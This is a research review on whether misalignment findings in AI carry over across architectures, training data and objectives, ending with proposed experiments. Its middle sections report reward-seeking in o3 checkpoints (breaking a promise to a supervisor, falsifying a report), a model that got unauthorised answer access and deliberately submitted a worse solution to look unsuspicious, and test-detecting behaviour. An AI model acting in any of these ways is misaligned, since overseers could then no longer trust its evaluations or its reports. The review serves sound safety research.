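KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Yet researchers trained an adversary, a program built only to beat one fixed opponent, and it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. The adversary steered the game towards a rare type of position that KataGo misjudged. People can learn to copy the trick and can easily teach a novice to defend against it.

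In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether KataGo was vulnerable because its network was convolutional. Convolutional networks focus on local patterns, which might make them poor at judging groups of stones that spread over a large area. They replaced the network with a vision transformer, which uses attention to relate distant parts of the board directly. The result was the first Go program using a vision transformer to play at a professional level, but it still lost to the same class of attack.

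Tseng and colleagues also kept the convolutional design and changed the training. KataGo's developers had added positions from the original attack to its training, and the updated program never lost to the original adversary. Further training then raised that adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. Next, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary to find the defender's weaknesses and then trained the defender against it. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's computing, won 81% of its games when the defender used a moderate amount of search. Defenders learned to handle the versions of the attack they had trained against but not close variations, even though people find all the versions about equally easy to answer.

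The swap is good evidence that this weakness does not require convolution. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is the most likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet the positions it misjudges. They infer this by elimination, and the experiment doesn't test it. Both programs learned the same game by self-play and combined a network with search, so the fault could lie in any of these or in something that all neural networks share. The swap also replaced a convolutional network with a transformer, so it shows that an older architecture's failure persists in a newer one, whereas alignment researchers more often need to know whether a transformer's failure would persist in its successor.

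Tseng and colleagues note that image classifiers and language models are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Human text and next-token prediction are therefore unlikely to be the root of the problem. But it is unclear whether these attacks exploit the same weakness, since an attack on an image classifier may change pixels too slightly for a person to notice, while an attack on a chat model may be a story that a person would see through at once.

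### Reward-seeking during one o3 training run

In language models, the nearest counterpart to running right instead of fetching the coin is aiming at whatever the grader rewards instead of what the developer intended. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. Højmark and colleagues call this aim reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one with the intended aim behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right behavior.

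Langosco and colleagues could separate the coin from the wall by moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the grader from everyone else by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which, for example, the grader rewards one way of writing Python lists (comprehensions) and users prefer another (loops). They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference between the copies is the measure:

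gap = rate(grader likes comprehensions, users like loops) − rate(grader likes loops, users like comprehensions)

Each rate is how often the copy writes comprehensions. The gap is negative if the model follows users and positive if it follows the grader. Using only one set of documents would be misleading, because a helpful model might reasonably assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

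To test the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right target for all three. When the grader-pleasing version had to choose between the grader and the user, the gap was 81 percentage points. The results were less clear for the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other kinds of task, perhaps because the original model already did.

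They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 versions of each checkpoint to cover three coding habits and every pairing of grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps in pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later models had simply become better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened those gaps too. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

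The most striking result concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish its task without the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Coming to believe that the grader valued honesty changed the late model's behaviour. The 87% does not mean that the documents made the model dishonest, because it had broken the promise about as often before it read any. A second test, in which the model came under pressure to falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Both tests used a conflict much like the ones in the documents, so they are weaker evidence about honesty in unrelated situations.

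Someone reading the models' reasoning might have missed the change. In separate tests, an early and a late checkpoint both mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

### Why traits that nobody rewards can spread

Højmark and colleagues measured a trend but did not explain it. Two papers from late 2026 try to say in general terms which traits reinforcement learning will spread, and one of them borrows its mathematics from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which in its simplest form is:

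change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z says whether an individual has the trait, w is how many copies it leaves, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if individuals with the trait tend to leave more copies. For a language model, the individuals are its possible answers, and w is how much more or less likely training makes each one. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confident tone, and these happen to be correct more often. If training gives the confident answers a w of 1.2 and the rest a w of 1, the covariance is 0.05 and the average w is 1.1. The share of confident answers rises by about 0.045, from 50% to 54.5%, even though the grader did not assess tone.

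The paper confirmed this in a small artificial model. The reward did not depend on the trait, but the trait became more common when it occurred with good answers and less common when it occurred with bad ones. If no answer had the trait at the start, it could not spread, however useful it would have been. The model was a table of answers. In a neural network, training on one answer also changes others, so applying the equation takes more care.

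Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a broader framework, the Trait Selection Decomposition, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues published on December 3. It is a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare.

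Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in about 10 updates, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000.

This is the opposite of what happened in CoinRun, where adding variety fixed the problem. Once the coin was moved in a few levels, agents that only ran right did worse. A model that correctly infers what each grader rewards does well in every new environment, so adding environments never penalises it. If the prediction holds for large models, adding variety could make this problem worse, even though it worked on the older systems.

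### Does the same name mean the same cause?

These cases add evidence to the theoretical argument that reward hacking is general. It has appeared in evolved creatures, game-playing agents and language models, which differ in their data, their objectives and how they improve. All of them had scores that people designed, but this doesn't weaken the claim, which is only about systems with such scores.

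Similar failures may still have different mechanisms. The boat agent repeated movements that had earned points, and nothing suggests that it represented a scorer. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about it. They note that a language model can also cheat out of narrow habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without any general interest in reward. Their experiment uses documents to change a model's beliefs about graders, so it cannot be run on the boat agent, which has no such beliefs.

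The two kinds of cheating seem connected in language models. When Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, its average gap in favour of the grader on a coding habit unrelated to cheating rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap for a second model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 to 15. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the blog post accompanying the paper, this matches Redwood's view that the second model had learned to cheat less thoroughly. These results don't show that a boat agent with more training would have started to reason about its score.

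The evidence for goal misgeneralisation comes from a narrower range of systems. CoinRun, the pneumonia classifier and o3 all involve neural networks and gradient descent. Langosco and colleagues add the example of evolution, in which natural selection favoured leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody can test it by rerunning human evolution under different conditions, as researchers can with CoinRun by moving the coin.

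### Failures with little evidence outside language models

Deliberate deception of evaluators is the most important failure with no clear example outside language models. The simulated hand fooled its human judges, but only because they had preferred clips in which it seemed to be grasping something. Lehman and colleagues' collection has a closer match. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that had sped up. The programs kept getting faster because they had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying when they received them.

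Ofria's programs needed only a fixed response to certain inputs, and only mutants with that response survived the test. From the outside, this resembles a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, which is one of the shortcuts that *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found in language models. Poker programs that trained against themselves also learned to bluff, though they bluffed their opponents and not the people assessing them.

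Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its language model Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Doing this requires some idea of who might check and what they would conclude. Such ideas could come from human writing, or a capable enough system might acquire them by dealing with overseers. The older systems can't help us decide between these explanations. The CoinRun agent, for example, could only run and jump, so its never having lied is no evidence that an agent trained without human text wouldn't lie.

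## What experiments would separate general findings from contingent ones?

Barez and colleagues describe separating general findings from architecture-specific ones as a promising direction for interpretability, and findings about behaviour need the same treatment. For example, to find out whether an AI that had never read human text would learn to deceive its overseers, researchers would have to build one and compare it with an otherwise identical AI that had. Most comparisons so far have used whatever models were available, which differed in several ways at once.

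### Same data, different architecture

The best template comes from research on capability. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer and a Mamba from scratch, each with about 420 million parameters, and varied the training text, tokeniser, architecture, model size, context length and optimiser settings. Together with models released by others, this gave more than 6,000 checkpoints to compare.

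It is hard to compare two models when one is simply better than the other. Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's loss, or prediction error, on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. For any one set-up, the checkpoints fall along a curve:

L(test) ≈ K · (L(text) − E(text))^κ + E(test)

The two E's are the lowest losses such a model could reach, and K and κ are fitted to the data. More training moves a model down its curve, while a change that affects what the model learns moves it to a different curve. Researchers can therefore compare a Mamba model and a transformer that predict general text equally well, even if one needed more training to get there.

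The curve moved a long way when the training text changed, only slightly when the architecture or tokeniser changed, and little or not at all with the other changes. But all the training sets were mostly human writing, so the study compared kinds of human text with one another.

The tokeniser comparison also shows how an unnoticed difference between models can confound an experiment. Some models from another group fell well off the expected curve. Those models used the same table of vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, unlike the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained. The researchers suspect that this difference explains the gap, but they did not test it.

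A larger pair of models is available for alignment experiments. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took the recipe for Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, and replaced the attention in three quarters of its layers with a recurrent update called Gated DeltaNet. They kept most other settings the same and released the checkpoints, logs and training code.

The match is imperfect because the hybrid has 30 heads per layer instead of 32, and slightly more parameters. In the later stages of training, its developers also doubled the batch size, used a somewhat different data mixture and changed how the model handles word positions in long texts. The checkpoints from the end of pretraining, the first stage, are therefore more closely matched than the finished models.

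Equal training left the two models with different abilities. The hybrid reached the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. At the end of pretraining it was ahead in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but behind in coding (17.1 against 19.6), so no single checkpoint will match the transformer on everything. It makes sense to match the models on whatever ability the misbehaviour requires, which is coding in an experiment with insecure code.

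An average can also hide an effect of architecture. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared the two Olmo models token by token. The hybrid gave the correct token about 3.9% more probability on content words such as nouns and verbs, about 2.4% more on function words such as "the", and almost no more on long phrases that repeated earlier text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role, and the transformer was better at closing brackets.

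We might therefore expect architecture to matter for some safety tests and not others. Obeying a rule that appears word for word early in a prompt partly requires looking it up. Tracking who has authorised what, as permissions change, requires updating a record. A study that included only one kind of test could easily miss a difference between architectures.

Li and Merrill preferred the Olmo pair to a similar pair from Nvidia because Nvidia's transformer and hybrid also differ in normalisation, position encoding, attention settings and activation functions. Any of these could cause a difference in behaviour.

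### Same architecture, non-human data

This design requires data that comes from neither people nor models that learned from people. Records of randomly generated programs, simulated physics, and games between programs that taught themselves to play would all qualify. Stories written by a language model would not, even strange ones, because the model learned from human writing.

A model that has never seen English can't answer a questionnaire about its values, so the test needs a task that requires no language and is new to both models. The same reinforcement learning procedure could train both to move goods around a simulated warehouse. A simple program would check only one part of the warehouse and deduct points for damage there, so a model could raise its score by moving broken goods elsewhere.

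Hiding goods in one fixed corner would be ordinary reward hacking. The researchers could test for something closer to deception by moving the inspector after training. A model that had learned to track what the inspector can see would choose a new hiding place, while one that had learned a fixed habit would keep using the old corner.

The two sets of pretraining data should be equally large, about equally predictable, and similar in how far apart related items are. Otherwise one model may simply have learned more. When Tice and colleagues removed documents about AI, for example, they repeated other documents to fill the gap, so the filtered model still trained on 500 billion tokens, 453.5 billion of them unique.

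A third data set, made up of human writing that hardly mentions people, such as chemistry papers and mathematical proofs, would help to interpret any difference. If a model trained on it hid goods as often as the model trained on ordinary text, stories about human deceit would be an unlikely cause.

### A different objective or optimiser

To test whether a finding depends on the training objective, researchers could train one transformer to predict the next token and another, on the same text, to fill in hidden tokens as a diffusion model does. The second model both gives up left-to-right order and fills in several positions at once. Adding a third model that writes one token at a time in random order would separate the effects of these two changes. Researchers would have to match the models on task scores, because their losses aren't directly comparable.

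Experiments that compare optimisers should put equal effort into tuning each one. If a new optimiser is run with the old one's settings, a different result may only show that those settings were wrong for it. Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning with plain gradient descent, for example, but Tang and colleagues found it with the same optimiser at a much higher learning rate. Evolutionary search would be a more radical change than replacing Adam with Muon, but it is practical mainly for small networks.

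### Seeds and predictions

Two training runs of the same design can behave differently if they start from different random seeds. Suppose this alone makes a misbehaviour rate vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If we compare one run of each of two designs, the difference has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a gap of 6 points is very weak evidence that the designs differ. With five runs of each design, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 2.5 points.

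Few alignment studies have enough compute to train several designs several times each at scale. The error bars in Tice and colleagues' results show variation between eight wordings of the questions, not between training runs. Each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips, so four designs with five runs each would take about 400,000 hours at that size. By a rough calculation, a 420-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs only about 20 hours, so the same twenty runs would take about 400 hours.

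Researchers should also write down in advance what they will measure and what result would count against their hypothesis. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compared four transformers and one Mamba by how often pairs of models agreed on an item's nearest neighbour. At the final layer, on one set of test items, pairs of transformers scored 0.388 and pairs that included Mamba scored 0.230. Three quarters of the way through the networks, the gap was only 0.014. Researchers who chose the layer after seeing these results could report either a clear effect of architecture or almost none.

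Comparisons between architectures also need to cover several model sizes. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) ranked each model's layers by how much removing them damaged the model, and again by how much fine-tuning changed them. The two rankings mostly ran in opposite directions in transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, and in the same direction in Mamba models. In hybrids they were nearly unrelated. The architectures do differ, then, and the difference could affect which layers safety training changes most. But the pattern faded in larger transformers, so a comparison at one size would have been incomplete.

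### A two-by-two example

Changing one ingredient at a time can miss cases where two ingredients work together. A factorial design avoids this by training models with every combination of ingredients. The numbers below are invented and show how often models hid damaged goods from the inspector's new position, averaged over five runs of each combination.

| | Human text | Synthetic non-human data |
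|---|---|---|
| Attention | 20% | 3% |
| Recurrence | 19% | 4% |

The average effect of data is the mean of the differences along the two rows:

((20 − 3) + (19 − 4)) / 2 = 16 points

The average effect of architecture is the mean of the differences down the two columns:

((20 − 19) + (3 − 4)) / 2 = 0 points

The interaction, the amount by which the effect of data depends on architecture, is 17 − 15 = 2 points. If runs of the same design vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error is 1.8 points for each average effect and 3.6 for the interaction. The average effect of data is about nine times its standard error, but the interaction is only about half of its standard error and could easily be noise.

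These results suggest that the behaviour depends on human text and carries over from attention to recurrence. We would expect it in a Mamba assistant, but have much less reason to expect it in an AI trained only in simulations. The remaining 3% to 4% could be a weaker general tendency, or clumsiness that happens to look like hiding. Running the same test with an inspector that deducts no points would help to tell them apart.

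Other results would have meant something different:

| Attention, human text | Recurrence, human text | Attention, synthetic | Recurrence, synthetic | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 19% | 3% | The behaviour depends on attention |
| 20% | 12% | 11% | 3% | Attention and human text each add to it |
| 20% | 4% | 3% | 4% | It needs attention and human text together |
| 20% | 19% | 20% | 3% | Either one is enough |
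| 20% | 19% | 21% | 20% | It depends on neither, so the cause is something all four share |
| 3% | 4% | 3% | 4% | The test didn't produce the behaviour |
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 20% | Each ingredient's effect reverses when the other changes |

In the last row, both average effects are zero even though the rates range from 4% to 20%. Researchers should therefore report all four rates, not just the averages. The result in the fifth row would be the best evidence that the behaviour is general, but the four designs would still share an objective, an optimiser and a reward that people wrote.

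The main threat to the original reading is that the models may differ in ability. If models trained on synthetic data seldom learned to carry goods, they would hide few of them, however inclined they were to hide them. All four designs should do the honest version of the task equally well before anyone compares how often they cheat.

### Rerunning studies and getting help from aligned models

Some alignment researchers argue that even if the first AI able to take control from people isn't a language model, work on language models would still be useful in two ways.

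The more obvious is direct transfer, or repeating the research on the new system. A test that uses only inputs and outputs doesn't depend on the system's internals, so the same software can run it. Many experiments with deliberately flawed models would also be easy to repeat. Researchers could give the new AI a hidden goal and see whether a separate team can find it, or train it on tasks with loopholes and watch how it behaves elsewhere. They would need new results but would already know which questions to ask. This assumes that people can train the new AI to do specific things, and that it isn't yet far beyond human ability.

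Indirect transfer means using aligned language models to help build, test and supervise the new system. A trusted model could look through the new system's training data, monitor its actions or design experiments on it. The two systems don't have to work alike, but the language model has to be trustworthy, since one with goals of its own might sabotage the work or steer the new system towards those goals. It would also have to try hard on work that people can't easily check. Better-aligned models might also help less careful developers build dangerous systems sooner.

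Supporters of direct transfer themselves raise a serious objection to it. A new kind of AI may generalise differently from a language model, so a test that predicts behaviour in one may run without errors on the other and produce a meaningless score. For example, a questionnaire might identify language models that flatter their users but fail to predict how the new AI treats its users. A flaw that researchers train into a system may also differ from one that would arise naturally, and this difference could be larger or smaller in the new system.

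The two-by-two design doesn't address this objection, because it only works if the test measures the same thing in every cell. The warehouse test is better in this respect because it records what the model does, not its answer about what it would do. But hiding crates from a simple inspector may still be weak evidence of how a system would treat human overseers.

### What small alternatives can't show

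Controlled comparisons of architectures still use much smaller models than the leading ones. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), a systematic study of how best to combine transformer and Mamba layers, tested models with up to 3 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is nearly a thousand times larger, but no transformer with the same training appears to exist for comparison.

Some behaviours appear only in capable models. Emergent misalignment was common in GPT-4.1 but close to zero in the weaker models that Betley and colleagues tested. The Mamba model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, so it was unlikely to be able to plan a deception. If a small transformer doesn't show a behaviour either, we can't attribute its absence from a small Mamba to architecture. Researchers should first find the smallest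 transformer that reliably shows the behaviour, then build a model with the alternative architecture at that size.

A positive result from a small model is more informative than a negative one. If a 420-million-parameter network trained without human text learned to hide things from a moving inspector, we would know that this behavior requires neither human text nor a very large model. We still wouldn't know whether larger models of the same kind would hide things more often.

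Most alternative language models also share their training text with transformers. Their developers often start with settings chosen for transformers, which may make the newer designs look worse than they are.

The hardest obstacle is that no list of alternative architectures can include designs nobody has conceived. *Foom & Doom 1* expects researchers to discover a far more powerful kind of AI with a fairly simple core. It also suggests that if very little further research separated the first such system from a superhuman one, probably nobody would use the system, even inside the company that built it, before it could take over. That would leave little or no time to repeat old studies on it.

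That forecast may well be wrong, but it affects which experiments to run now. Comparing today's architectures prepares us only for those architectures. If researchers instead vary the ingredients, they can reach conditional conclusions, such as "this appears wherever training rewards a proxy, with or without human text", which could apply to a system nobody has yet imagined. They could also have a program assemble networks at random and keep any that learn, which would make the sample depend less on human taste, though people would still supply the parts.

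### Three experiments to run now

The most useful new experiment would be the two-by-two comparison of data and architecture, in a task without language. Removing human writing would test the leading explanation for several findings at once. The small version needs little enough compute to repeat with many seeds. However, small models may not learn to hide anything, so the researchers would need to adjust the task until the attention model trained on human text sometimes did. They should then keep the task unchanged and write down their predictions before training the other three designs.

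An experiment on emergent misalignment in the Olmo pair would be quicker, because the models already exist. Researchers would fine-tune both pretraining checkpoints on insecure code, and separate copies on secure code, with several seeds for each. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model, so researchers need not wait for chat training. If the effect comes from what models learn about harm from human text, insecure code should raise the rate of harmful answers by about the same amount in both models. A much smaller rise in the hybrid, after matching for coding ability, would suggest that attention matters.

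A similar rise in both models would not show that attention is unnecessary, because a quarter of the hybrid's layers still use it. Each model was also pretrained only once, and extra fine-tuning seeds can't make up for that. If the transformer barely changed, the experiment would have to wait for a larger pair of models.

The third experiment would test whether safety evaluations predict behaviour equally well in both architectures. Researchers could make thirty versions of each Olmo model, varying how much they flattered users or cheated on tests. Each version would take a standard evaluation and then do a realistic task in which flattery or cheating was rewarded. If evaluation scores had a correlation of 0.8 with behaviour on the task among the transformers but only 0.2 among the hybrids, a good score would be much weaker evidence that a hybrid would behave well, even if both groups had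 the same average score. Thirty versions of each model would be enough to distinguish those two correlations.

Experiments that change the optimiser are less urgent. Optimiser settings had little or no effect in the study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, although it measured only prediction error. Reward hacking has also already appeared without gradient descent, in simulated creatures that evolved.
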